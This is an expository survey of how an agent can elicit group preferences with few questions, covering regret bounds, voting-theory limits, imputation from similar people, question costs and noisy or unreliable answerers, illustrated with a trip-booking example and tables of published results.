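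A group that accepts some risk can avoid many more questions. In the Dublin data, the strategy cut the minimax regret to 18% of its initial value after 5.82 comparisons per voter, while the other two methods needed more than 24.

The method also worked for shortlists. Lu and Boutilier drew groups of 100 voters from the sushi data and looked for the best three kinds to offer, assuming that each voter cares only about her favourite on the list. The agent needed about 10 comparisons per voter to bring the maximum regret close to zero and about 20 to bring it to zero, compared with 25 when it asked at random.

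To make these savings, the agent chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, so it may interrupt the same person repeatedly and keep people waiting for one another. Lu and Boutilier contrast this with a method by Kalech and co-workers, which questions everybody in rounds. With that method, voters in small elections (up to 30 voters and 50 options) had to rank up to 10–40% fewer options.

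### Why the theorems are more pessimistic

Voting theory seems to rule out large savings. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that for several common voting rules, including Borda, finding the winner can require on the order of *nm* log *m* bits of communication, where *n* is the number of voters and *m* the number of options. Collecting every voter's complete ranking takes about as much, because there are *m*! possible rankings and identifying one takes roughly *m* log *m* bits. For many rules, working out which votes to collect is also NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

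The theorem about communication concerns the worst possible election, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments. It shows that the agent can save almost no questions for some sets of preferences, but not that such preferences are common. Lu and Boutilier simulated groups of 100 voters ranking 20 options, varying how closely the voters agreed. The agent needed nearly complete rankings when the voters' rankings were almost uniformly random, and fewer questions as agreement increased. An agent serving a team whose members' preferences have little in common may therefore save fewer questions than the sushi results suggest.

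The theorem also assumes that the agent must find the exact winner with certainty. Lu and Boutilier cite a result by Lee and co-workers for an agent that only needs to find an approximate winner with high probability. The number of comparisons this agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of options and doesn't depend on the number of voters. That greatly reduces the questioning for an electorate of thousands, but helps little with a team of three.

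The agent can also ask fewer questions if it knows that people's preferences have a certain structure. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as might be true of office temperatures. Conitzer showed that, under certain assumptions about what the agent knows, the number of comparisons it needs from each person then grows only in proportion to the number of options.

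### Estimating the answers but waiting for proof

An agent can use probabilities to choose its questions without relying on them for its final decision. Dery's *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory* develops two such heuristics. In both, the agent estimates how people are likely to answer, but it stops asking only when one option must win whatever the remaining answers are. If its estimates are poor, it asks more questions than necessary but still chooses the right option, provided people answer truthfully.

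Dery first applies them to range voting, in which people rate options on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. The agent calculates each option's lowest possible total by filling in every missing rating with the minimum, and its highest possible total by filling them in with the maximum. It stops asking when one option's lowest possible total exceeds every other option's highest.

With the information-gain heuristic, the agent chooses the person and option whose rating would most reduce its uncertainty about which option will win. This uncertainty bears more directly on the decision than uncertainty about everyone's preferences. The expected-score heuristic is simpler. The agent takes the option with the highest possible total and asks the person likely to rate it highest. With three people and ratings from 1 to 3, every option can initially reach 9. If the first person asked gives an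 option a rating of 2, its highest possible total falls to 8, and the agent turns to another option that can still reach 9.

Dery tested both heuristics on film ratings from Netflix, with groups of 10 to 30 people and the same number of films. The expected-score heuristic needed 51% of the ratings on average. The information-gain heuristic needed 63% or 77%, depending on which past ratings it used for its estimates. Asking at random needed 95%, and having everyone name their favourites in turn needed 91%, although that method was not designed for asking one person about one option at a time. The expected-score heuristic was also best on students' ratings of restaurants and pubs. In simulations with no clear pattern in people's tastes, the information-gain heuristic did better.

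Under the Borda count, the agent asks for comparisons, and the expected-score heuristic chooses the comparison expected to raise the leading option's probability of winning the most. This heuristic reduced the number of questions by up to 60%, while the information-gain heuristic did no better than random. According to Dery, this is because less uncertainty doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to a proven winner. For example, if three options' chances change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 50%, 50% and 0%, the entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 1, but the agent is less sure which option will win. These tests involved only five films or six kinds of sushi, because the method keeps a probability for every possible ranking, and ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings.

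Hines and Larson (2011) also look for a compromise between relying on prior knowledge and doing without it. They argue that existing methods either need strong prior knowledge of people's preferences or can be too cautious and therefore inefficient. Their agent uses the preferences of people it has already questioned to question the rest more efficiently, and its operator can choose the balance between prior knowledge and efficiency. The people it questions first are likely to bear more of the burden of answering.

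### When one answer implies others

The voting methods so far treat each option as a separate item, so learning that someone prefers one hotel to another reveals nothing about a third. *Incremental Preference Elicitation in Multi-Attribute Domains for Choice and Ranking* (Benabbou, Di Sabatino Di Diodoro and colleagues, 2016) instead describes options by attributes, such as cheapness and comfort. It assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of these attributes, with weights the agent doesn't know.

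Suppose Ana prefers a hotel that scores 3 for cheapness and 1 for comfort to one that scores 1 and 3. Cheapness must then matter at least as much to her as comfort, so she can't prefer a hotel that scores 2 and 5 to one that scores 5 and 2. Each answer places a linear constraint on her possible weights, and the agent calculates the worst case for the Borda count over the weights that remain.

Benabbou and colleagues simulated ten people choosing among 30 options with five attributes. After 20 questions per person, Lu and Boutilier's original strategy left more than 40% of the initial regret. The same strategy using attributes left less than 10%, and it had found the winner by 30 questions. This comparison favours the version with attributes, because the simulated people's preferences were weighted sums of the attributes, as that version assumes. A real person who wants comfort only when a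 hotel is far from the station would not fit this assumption.

A simpler version did better still. It picked a person at random and asked a question that could reduce the current worst case, moving on to someone else if that person's answers could no longer help. Benabbou and colleagues were somewhat surprised that this beat searching for the best combination of person and question. One possible reason is that they generated everyone's weights at random in the same way, so nobody was systematically more important to ask. The search strategy may also have needed more questions because it was optimistic about the answers it would get. Either way, choosing the person carefully does not always help.

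With the simpler version, the agent needed about 30 to 35 questions per person to find the winner among 50 options with five attributes. The number per person stayed about the same with 50 people instead of ten, or with 100 options instead of 50, but rose to slightly more than 50 with seven attributes. The recommended option was usually close to the best after only a few questions, so the agent used most of its questions to prove that its recommendation was good.

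### One wrong answer

The main weakness of all these methods is that they treat every answer as certain. Suppose Ben's true margin is −3, but he misreads the question and says it is positive. The agent rules out every negative value, including the true one, and concludes that the team can lose at most 1.5 by booking the lake. If Ana's margin is −1 and Chloe's is −0.5, the team loses 4.5, three times the supposed maximum.

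An agent with probabilities could recover from a wrong answer if it allowed for errors. If Ben mistakenly said "lake", an independent "city" from him later would cancel it out. An agent that has ruled out the truth can restore it only by discarding an earlier answer, and it may never find out that it should. Lu and Boutilier's agent never asks for a comparison it could infer, so no later answer can contradict an earlier one. This saves questions but prevents the agent from noticing a mistake. Its inferences can also spread an error, since a false "B over C" combined with a true "A over B" gives "A over C", which may be false too.

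If each answer is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, a voter who makes 12 comparisons has a 54% chance of getting them all right. In a large electorate, many of these errors may cancel out or concern options with no chance of winning, but in a team of three, one mistake by Ben can decide the booking. None of the experiments with these methods measured the effect of wrong answers, because the simulated voters always answered according to their true preferences.

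## Learning about some people from other people's answers

The calculations for the trip assumed that the agent can't infer anything about one person's margin from another's, but in real groups it often can. If one parent of small children wants the shorter drive, the other parents on the team probably do too. Filling in their answers without asking them is called **imputation**. It saves questions but works best for people who resemble others in the group.

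### When two people think alike

Suppose an agent serves three people, A, B and C, who must choose between two options. Each person's margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, so it measures how unsure the agent is. A's and B's margins have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually favour the same option to a similar degree. C's margin is independent of both.

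The agent maximises the sum of the margins, *S*. Its variance is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, because A's and B's margins tend to be high or low together. An exact answer from person *i*, whose margin is *M<sub>i</sub>*, reduces this variance by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M_i,S)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(M_i)}.$$

A's margin has a covariance of 1.8 with the sum (1 from A's own margin and 0.8 from B's), so A's answer reduces the sum's variance by 1.8² = 3.24. C's answer reduces it by only 1. The EVOI is about 0.72 for asking A and 0.40 for asking C. If nobody's margins were correlated, the EVOI of asking any one person would be 0.40.

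| Person | Variance of the sum removed if asked first | Variance of the sum removed if asked after A | Share of own variance explained by A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.24 | – | 100% |
| B | 3.24 | 0.36 | 64% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With two questions, the agent should ask A and then C, since A's answer already gives it a good idea of what B wants. With only one question, it should ask A. It then knows A's margin exactly, has explained 64% of B's variance and knows no more about C than before.

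Correlation can also make a question less valuable. If A and B had a correlation of −0.8, they would usually want opposite things, and B's margin would cancel most of A's. A's answer would then remove only 0.04 of the sum's variance, so the agent should ask C first. But A's answer would still explain 64% of B's variance, so an agent that wanted to understand each person, rather than make one joint decision, would start with A or B.

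The two goals also lead to different choices in larger groups. Suppose nine people's margins all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and a tenth person's margin is independent of theirs. The first answer from the nine removes about 55 of the sum's variance, and the next four remove 6.1, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8. The tenth person's answer always removes 1. An agent minimizing the sum's variance therefore questions four of the nine before the tenth person, unless the welfare function gives the tenth person extra weight. An agent minimizing the total of the ten individual variances questions the tenth person second, because a second answer from the nine would remove only 0.86 of that total.

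All of this depends on the agent being right about the correlation. If A's margin is 1, the agent estimates B's at 0.8. If their preferences are in fact unrelated, the agent has counted A's preference 1.8 times and B's not at all.

### Predicting tastes from recorded attributes

An agent can estimate how people's preferences are related from what it has on record about them, such as age or salary. In the model of Azari Soufiani and colleagues, these attributes affect tastes in the same way for everyone, so each answer helps the agent predict the preferences of people it hasn't asked.

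The agent begins with complete rankings from a few people chosen at random. From these it estimates the options' common appeal, the effects of the attributes, and the uncertainty in both. For each combination of attributes among the people it hasn't asked, it then calculates how much a ranking from such a person would improve the estimates. It asks a random person with the combination that would improve them most for a complete ranking, updates its estimates and repeats. Because the agent chooses people only by their recorded attributes, it has no reason to prefer one of two people whose attributes match, even if one has very unusual tastes.

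The evidence that this targeting works is weak. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people and compared several ways of choosing whom to ask. When the options differed clearly in their common appeal, the criterion based on information gain did worse than choosing people at random. The criterion they proposed did better than random, and a standard criterion that focuses on where the estimates are least certain did better still. Only a few of these differences were statistically significant, even at the 90% level. When common appeal mattered less, no criterion was clearly best for the joint ranking. With real sushi rankings, none of the criteria worked well for the joint ranking, and none of the differences for individual rankings was significant.

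### Finding similar people from their answers

An agent can also judge how similar people are by comparing their answers. One method that does this builds on *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016), which deals with a single user and products that have too many possible configurations for the agent to list. Max-margin learning searches for weights on the product's attributes that make the options a user chose score as far as possible above the ones she rejected. The paper extends this to a set of different weightings, which yields a varied set of products the agent can ask the user to compare.

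In the version for several users, the agent keeps such a set of weightings for each person, and each weighting represents one possibility for that person's unknown utility function. At each step the agent chooses which user to question and then what to ask. It compares the sets to find similar users and uses what it learns about one user's preferences to inform its estimates for the others. If Ana and Ben have both favoured cheap hotels so far, Ana's next answer can also change the agent's estimate for Ben. In simulations, this approach compared favourably with simple adaptations of single-user methods.

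This approach can tell apart two people whose records look the same, if both have answered some questions. It is less helpful at the start, when the agent has no answers to compare.

### Using one voter's ranking to question the next

If voters' preferences are single-peaked along some ordering of the options, the agent can use the first voter's ranking to choose its questions for everyone after her. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, shows how to do this even if the agent doesn't know the ordering.

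Suppose six possible meeting places lie along a road in the order E, C, B, F, A, D, but the agent doesn't know this order. The first voter has ranked them A, D, F, B, C, E. The agent finds the second voter's favourite, C, by comparing the options one by one. The first voter prefers A, D, F and B to C, so the agent asks the second voter whether she prefers each of D, F and B to A. She prefers F and B to A, but not D.

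An option that each voter prefers to the other's favourite must lie between the two favourites. F and B therefore lie between A and C, and the two voters must rank them in opposite orders. Since the first voter prefers F to B, the agent knows without asking that the second voter prefers B to F. It now has the partial ranking C, B, F, A, and it needs only three more comparisons to put D last and E second.

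With *m* options, the agent needs at most 4*m* − 6 comparisons for each later voter. If the order of the options is known in advance, the agent needs at most *m* − 2 + ⌈log₂ *m*⌉. The table compares these limits with the most comparisons needed by merge sort, a standard sorting method that does not use single-peakedness.

| Number of options | Merge sort | Another voter's ranking known | Order along the line known |
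|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 34 | 12 |
| 100 | 573 | 394 | 105 |

For ten options, the guaranteed maximum number of comparisons is higher when the agent uses another voter's ranking than when it sorts the options from scratch. In Conitzer's simulations, the agent needed about 3*m* comparisons on average, which is still about 30 here. A small team choosing from a short list therefore saves questions only if the agent knows the order in advance. The agent needs far fewer questions if the team only wants the option that beats every other in a majority vote. With an odd number of voters, that option is the median of their favourites, and an agent that knows the order can find each person's favourite among ten options with at most four comparisons.

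The method can fail badly for someone who doesn't fit the pattern. Conitzer describes a left-wing voter choosing among eight candidates, numbered from left to right. She ranks them in that order, except that she puts candidate 5, a friend, just above candidate 4. An agent given the left-to-right order first asks her to compare candidates 4 and 5. When she picks 5, it infers that her favourite is on the right. It ends up with the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which puts her true favourite, candidate 1, fifth.

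To catch such errors, the agent can ask the voter to compare each pair of neighbours in the ranking it has inferred. If any answer contradicts that ranking, the agent works out her ranking again without assuming single-peakedness. With ten options in a known order, the check adds at most nine comparisons per voter, bringing the total to at most 21, still fewer than 25. A voter who fails the check may have to answer up to 25 more, although the agent can reuse some of her earlier answers. The agent then has her true ranking.

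When the order is unknown, the first voter's ranking may be unusual, in which case nearly every later voter could fail the check. Conitzer suggests switching to another voter's ranking if too many voters fail. If 10% of voters are atypical and the agent always uses the previous voter's ranking, the current and previous voters both fit the pattern 81% of the time.

### Choosing questions and respondents for a whole population

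Ding and colleagues use both recorded attributes and answers. Their agent surveys the members in rounds. In each round it picks one question and puts it to a fixed share of the members, such as 10%. It never asks the target questions, whose answers it has to predict for everyone.

The agent relies on two models trained on other people's survey answers. The first is a language model that predicts a person's next answer from their earlier ones. The second is a graph neural network, which learns from a network of linked items. Each person is linked to their recorded attributes, such as "age 18–29", and to the answers they have chosen. The model combines information along these links to give every person *v* and every possible answer *c* an embedding, which is a list of numbers written *h<sub>v</sub>* or *h<sub>c</sub>*. People with similar attributes and answers get similar embeddings. To score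 an answer for a person, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The better the embeddings match, the higher this score, written *h<sub>v</sub>* · *h<sub>c</sub>*. The probability that the person gives the answer then follows the rule

$$\Pr(c)\ \propto\ e^{(h_v\cdot h_c)/\tau},$$

scaled so that the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question add up to 1. The number *τ* controls how strongly the match matters.

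Each round has four steps:

1. For every question it could ask, the agent uses the language model to simulate each member's answer and estimate the information gain about that member's answers to the target questions. It adds up these gains over all members and picks the question with the highest total.
2. It divides the members into as many clusters as it can ask people, putting those with similar embeddings together, and questions the person at the centre of each cluster.
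3. It adds their answers to the network, recalculates the embeddings and uses them to impute everyone else's answers to the same question.
4. It adds both the real and the imputed answers to the members' histories and starts the next round.

The first step calculates the gain as if everyone would answer, although only a few people will. This makes choosing a question much simpler, but it can favour a question that matters a little to everyone over one that matters a lot to a few people.

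### What the guarantee assumes

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing in this way, without planning later rounds, is near-optimal under four assumptions. Three are the conditions that the theorem by Nemhauser and co-workers places on the value of a set of answers, including submodularity. The fourth concerns the question that would be best if everyone answered it. When only *k* people can answer, this question must still provide at least a fraction *η* of the gain from the best question for *k* people.

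If the agent chose the question and the respondents together, its answers would be worth at least (1 − *e*<sup>−2</sup>)/2, or about 43%, of the best possible total. When it chooses the question first, the guarantee becomes

$$\frac{1-e^{-2\eta}}{2}.$$

This is about 32% if *η* is 0.5, and it approaches zero as *η* does.

The fourth assumption is the one that matters for unusual people. Suppose a team of 20 includes one wheelchair user. A question about budgets would give 0.1 bits about each person, and a question about wheelchair access would give one bit about the wheelchair user and nothing about anyone else. No one's answer helps to predict another's. The agent picks the budget question because it would give two bits in total if everybody answered, while the access question would give only one. But if the agent can ask only one person, the budget question gives 0.1 bits, while asking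 the wheelchair user about access would give one bit. Here *η* can be at most 0.1, and the guarantee falls to about 9%.

Ding and colleagues say that the assumption excludes questions whose information is concentrated on an arbitrarily small group of respondents. They consider this reasonable because their questions are meant to reveal something the whole population shares. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent acting for a team, since a question that matters to only one member may be the most important one to ask.

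The guarantee also covers a slightly different procedure from the one tested. In the theorem, the agent picks the respondents whose answers provide the most information, while in the experiments it picks the centres of clusters, which is easier but may select different people.

### How much it improves predictions

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three sets of real survey answers, training the models on people from the American South and testing them on people from the West. The largest gains they highlight came from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of American political attitudes in which respondents supported or opposed each of 30 policies. When the agent could ask 10% of respondents in each round, its predictions were 17.1% more accurate than those of the strongest alternative after one round and 12.6% more accurate after four. These gains are relative, so going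 from 60% to 70% correct would be a gain of about 17%.

The alternatives did not use the graph model, and much of the improvement seems to come from its imputation. In a separate test, turning on imputation helped considerably more than choosing better questions. Imputation with a language model alone, one person at a time, did not consistently improve accuracy, and the predictions often became overconfident as the agent added more guesses to people's histories.

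To see who benefited, Ding and colleagues ranked respondents by sensitivity, which they define as the accuracy of predictions about a person when the agent sees all of that person's answers, minus the accuracy when it sees none and relies on imputation. They call the top 10% "hard" respondents and the top 5% "extreme". The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on CES after four rounds.

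| Share asked | How the agent chose them | Everyone | Hard 10% | Extreme 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 76.0 | 47.7 | 42.0 |
| 30% | At random | 78.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| 30% | Cluster centres | 79.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| 50% | At random | 79.3 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| 50% | Cluster centres | 80.1 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| Everyone | – | 80.6 | 86.1 | 90.9 |

The agent hardly needs to ask most people anything. Imputation alone gets 76% of the predictions right, perhaps because the recorded attributes include party and ideology. Hearing from everybody adds less than five percentage points. For the hard respondents, however, imputation alone does slightly worse than a coin toss.

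Choosing cluster centres rather than random people improves the overall result by less than one point, but it improves predictions for the hard respondents by 4.3 points when the agent asks 30% of people and by 6.6 points when it asks 50%. The pattern was similar in OpinionQA, a dataset drawn from Pew Research Center surveys, where the gains for hard respondents were 3.2 and 4.9 points. These results are evidence that a method that relies on similarity does not have to neglect people who are unlike the rest.

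However, hard respondents had the most to gain. On CES, asking 30% of people closed 65% of the gap between imputation alone and full information for the population as a whole, but only 54% of the much larger gap for hard respondents. On OpinionQA, it closed 43% of the gap for the population and 45% for hard respondents.

### Whether planning ahead helps

The agent might serve hard respondents better if it planned several rounds ahead. Ding and colleagues tested this by taking the ten questions the myopic rule ranked highest, simulating three possible continuations of the survey for each, and picking the question with the best average result. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after four rounds, averaged over five trials.

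| Share asked | Rule | Everyone | Hard 10% | Extreme 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Myopic | 48.8 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| 10% | Planning | 48.5 | 37.2 | 33.6 |
| 30% | Myopic | 50.0 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| 30% | Planning | 49.9 | 46.4 | 44.3 |
| 50% | Myopic | 50.7 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| 50% | Planning | 50.7 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the small and inconsistent gains from planning don't justify the much greater computation. That is sensible if the aim is average accuracy, which planning never improved. But when the agent could ask only 10% or 30% of people, planning raised accuracy for the hard respondents by 1.6 and 2.3 points and lowered it for the population as a whole by at most 0.3. Differences of this size over five trials may be due to chance. If they are real, an agent that cares about the principals it understands least has more reason to plan than the overall averages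 suggest.

### Who may still be missed

The definition of a hard respondent leaves out some of the people an agent is likely to misunderstand. It selects people whose own answers are useful for predicting their other answers. Once the agent has heard from everybody, it predicts the answers of the extreme 5% correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with an average of 80.6%. Someone whose views don't follow any familiar pattern may be hard to predict even after the agent has heard from them. If the agent's accuracy for such a person rises only from 30% to 35%, the person has a sensitivity of five points and doesn't count as hard, although the agent understands them poorly.

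The results for hard respondents also come from fairly large budgets. Ding and colleagues compare cluster centres with random choice when the agent asks 30% or 50% of people, but not when it asks 10%, where they report the large gain on CES. With many clusters, an unusual person may have their own cluster, in which case the agent will ask them. With few, the agent has to group that person with others, and the person at the centre will probably be more typical.

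A person can also be unusual in a way the agent can't detect. Before the first round, the network links people only to their recorded attributes, so two people with identical records have identical embeddings. If the agent questions neither of them, it imputes the same answers to both, and their embeddings remain identical in the next round. So the agent can seek out a member with an unusual profile, but not one with an ordinary profile and unusual opinions. For example, if A and B are the same age, earn the same and vote for the same party, the agent won't learn from asking A that B hates long drives.

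Conitzer's check would reveal this, because it tests the inferred ranking against each person's own answers. But it requires questioning everybody, which imputation is supposed to avoid. The agent could use fewer questions by asking each person just one whose answer it has already imputed. In a team of ten, that would take at most ten questions, and a wrong prediction would give the agent a reason to ask that person more.

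## People who cost more to ask or answer less reliably

The comparisons so far have mostly counted questions as if they all took the same time and effort. In a real team, Ben may be in meetings all day while Ana replies within a minute, and one of them may read questions more carefully than the other. Ignoring these differences can waste the agent's limited questions on slow or careless answers, but allowing for them may lead it to keep asking the same few people.

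### Three forms of budget

The simplest budget is a shared total, which the agent can use to question anyone. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) uses this kind of budget to study elections in which voters choose a committee.

A cap on the number of questions per person protects people from endless questioning, but it can stop the agent from asking enough questions of the person whose answers decide the result. In Shah and Yu's election with 101 voters, for example, the result depends on one voter who ranks the two leading candidates in the last two places out of 50. With a cap of ten questions per voter, the agent could ask 1,010 questions and still not find the winner.

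If each question carries a penalty, as in Boutilier's model, the agent subtracts that penalty from the value of the decision. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) apply this to a chatbot with one user who has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a task. If the chatbot asks about *k* of them and guesses *B* of the others wrongly, the user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, so each question lowers it as much as a wrong guess does.

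Suppose she has ten such preferences. She is equally likely to be one of two types with opposite tastes, and she departs from her type on each preference with probability 0.1. If the chatbot asks nothing, it gets five preferences wrong on average, so her expected utility is 5. If it asks one question, it can guess her type from the answer and gets about 1.6 of the other nine wrong on average, which raises her expected utility to about 7.4. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, so the chatbot should ask just one.

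To penalize questions for the effort they take, the agent must measure that effort on the same scale as utility, which it doesn't need to do with a shared total or a cap. Park and colleagues start with a one-to-one exchange rate between effort and utility, but note that it could differ in practice.

### Pricing Ana's and Ben's answers

Suppose that asking Ben about the trip costs 1.0 and asking Ana costs 0.2, on the same scale as their margins. Before costs, Ben's answer was worth 1.5 and Ana's 0.5. Subtracting the cost from each value favours asking Ben, by 0.5 to 0.3, but dividing each value by the cost favours asking Ana, by 2.5 to 1.5.

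The best plan is to ask Ana first. If she wants the lake, its expected value rises to 3, and asking Ben as well would be worth only 0.5, which is not enough to justify asking him. If she wants the city, asking Ben is worth 1.5, so the agent asks him too.

| Plan | Expected value of the booking | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask only Ana | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
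| Ask only Ben | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ask Ana, then Ben only if she wants the city | 2.25 | 0.7 | 1.55 |

The agent makes a slightly worse booking on average than if it had asked Ben straight away, but half the time it avoids the cost of asking him. A myopic agent that subtracts the cost of each question doesn't find this plan. It asks Ben first, and his answer determines the booking.

Dividing each question's value by its cost leads to the best plan here, but it can fail when the budget is fixed. With a budget of 1.0, an agent that asks Ana first has 0.8 left, which is not enough to ask Ben. Its questions are then worth 0.5 in total instead of 1.5. One safeguard is to check, before asking anyone, whether the best single question within the budget is worth more than the series of low-cost questions combined.

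Dividing a question's value by its cost is still a common rule. Wang and colleagues use it for their single-user agent, which asks useful free questions first and stops when the budget runs out or no question has positive value. They don't guarantee that the result is near the best possible, because they haven't shown that their measure of value has diminishing returns.

### How much effort a question takes

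Zhao and colleagues also divide a question's value by its cost, but they measure value by information gain. To set realistic prices, they timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, as they ranked New York hotels. Ranking a whole list took about 5.33 seconds per hotel. Ranking only the top *k* of ten hotels took about 32.25 + 1.38*k* seconds. Each extra favourite added little time, probably because the workers spent most of it reading the descriptions and forming an opinion. The researchers converted time into money at the workers' average pay, $3.16 an hour.

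Zimet and colleagues instead derive a cost from principles. For example, a question should cost more if it asks for everything another question does and then continues, and dividing options evenly should cost more than picking out one. Their formula for a question that sorts *c* options into *g* ranked groups is

$$\text{cost}=c\,g\,(1-v),$$

where *v* is the variance of the groups' shares of the options. The two approaches give very different relative costs.

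| Question | Pairs of options it puts in order | Time from Zhao and colleagues' estimates | Cost under Zimet and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two options | 1 | 10.7 seconds | 4 |
| Name the favourite of ten | 9 | 33.6 seconds | 16.8 |
| Split ten into a better and a worse half | 25 | not measured | 20 |
| Rank all ten | 45 | 53.3 seconds | 100 |

Going by the measured times, ranking all ten is efficient, because it takes five times as long as one comparison and orders 45 times as many pairs. Under the formula, splitting the list in half orders the most pairs per unit of effort. The experiments followed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues' agent often chose full rankings, and almost always did with one standard measure of information. Zimet and colleagues got the best results by repeatedly splitting the list. The type of question an agent prefers may therefore depend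 largely on how its designers measure effort.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on simulated people. With a budget of $0.90, the agent questioned 20 employees to predict which of ten options a separate group of five would choose. Accuracy was measured by comparing the predicted probability of each option winning with the true one. The agent matched the accuracy of random questioning with 20% less money under one voting rule and 23.5% less under another. The experiment doesn't show how much of these savings came from choosing informative questions and how much from considering their cost, because every method except random questioning did both.

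Neither study tests what happens when one person's time costs more than another's. Zhao and colleagues' framework lets the price vary by person and question, but the prices they measured depend only on the question. Zimet and colleagues acknowledge that effort may vary between voters, but their formula doesn't account for those differences.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

If Ben sometimes answers wrongly, the agent has to give his answer less weight. Suppose he answers correctly nine times in ten. After he says "lake", his expected margin is 3.2 instead of 4, and after he says "city" it is −3.2 instead of −4. The EVOI of asking him falls from 1.5 to 1.1. The table shows how it falls further as his answers become less reliable.

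| How often Ben answers correctly | EVOI of asking him |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.5 |
| 62.5% or less, down to 50% | 0 |

If Ben answers correctly 75% of the time, asking him is worth no more than asking Ana, assuming she always answers correctly. At 62.5%, his answer is still better than a coin toss but not reliable enough to justify changing the booking. With the penalty of 1.0 for asking him, he would barely be worth asking even at 90%.

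Ben may also not reply. If he ignores messages at random, a message to him is worth 1.5 times the probability that he replies. So if he replies less than a third of the time, an agent that can send only one message should write to Ana instead. But his silence can be informative. If he always objects when he wants the city and replies only half the time when he is happy with the lake, no reply means he wants the lake. The message is then worth the full 1.5, even though he replies to only three messages in four.

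A refusal, unlike silence, gives the agent a reason to stop asking. Wang and colleagues' agent removes a field from its list of possible questions once the user has refused to fill it in, but keeps the fields it hasn't asked about yet.

### Choosing among teachers

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, combine cost and reliability in one model. They start from the problem that systems learning from human feedback usually treat it all as if it came from one person, although in earlier studies annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

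Their model is the Hidden Utility Bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and sees what it receives each time. Here it sees which item it receives, but not how good the item is. At each step it can either choose an option or pay a teacher to compare two items. A teacher with rationality parameter *β* prefers item *x* to item *y* with probability

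$$\Pr(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(x)-U(y))}}.$$

The teacher answers at random when *β* is 0 and makes fewer mistakes as *β* rises. Mistakes are also rarer when the two items differ more in utility. With a *β* of 1, the teacher answers correctly 95% of the time when the utilities differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

The Active Teacher Selection method treats the problem as a POMDP in which the hidden part is the items' utilities and how often each option yields each item. At each step, the agent simulates many possible sequences of choices, questions and answers, then takes the first step with the best average result. It therefore plans ahead, unlike the myopic rule. With enough simulations, its choices approach the best possible ones, but there is no guarantee for a limited number.

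The first test used a system that recommends conferences to a student. A conference's papers may be applied, theoretical or about benchmarks. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors had *β* values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The only penalty for asking was that the student read no paper that day.

The agent had to learn how much better one kind of paper was than another. In one version, applied papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. A conference with 80% applied and 20% theory papers is then worth 6.6, and one with 20% applied and 80% benchmark papers is worth 5.6. If applied papers are worth 6 instead, the order of the three kinds stays the same, but the second conference is better, at 5.2 to 5.0.

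Across 20 such problems, Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average reward and estimated the papers' relevance most accurately. When the agent could choose when to ask but not whom, it typically failed to find the best conference. The comparison with simpler methods is less convincing because they explored for a fixed period and then estimated the utilities from the second professor's answers, which were almost random. With a *β* of 0.01, he prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time.

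When Freedman and colleagues raised the professors' prices, the agent asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less. Prices mattered more in a second experiment, a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a more accurate RT-PCR test costing $62. The agent found the best vaccine with few expensive tests, but an approach that chose vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned a slightly higher reward, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. By the measure the agent was trying to maximise, its questions cost more than they gained, although the trial would have been pointless without them.

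### When mistakes are useful

An agent can sometimes learn more from a less rational teacher, meaning one who makes more mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that this can happen when the agent already has a good idea which item is better but doesn't know by how much.

Suppose the lake is better than the city by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. A perfectly rational teacher says "lake" in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about which it is. A teacher with a *β* of 1 says "city" 27% of the time if the difference is 1, but 5% of the time if it is 3. If this teacher says "city", the probability that the difference is 1 rises from 50% to 85%.

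Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with *β* values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The agent had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness matter in a restaurant. At each step, it asked the teacher whose answer would most improve its estimates. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than when it always asked the most rational teacher, always asked one with a *β* of 1, or picked teachers at random. The agent first asked highly rational teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, then less rational ones, to learn how much each feature mattered.

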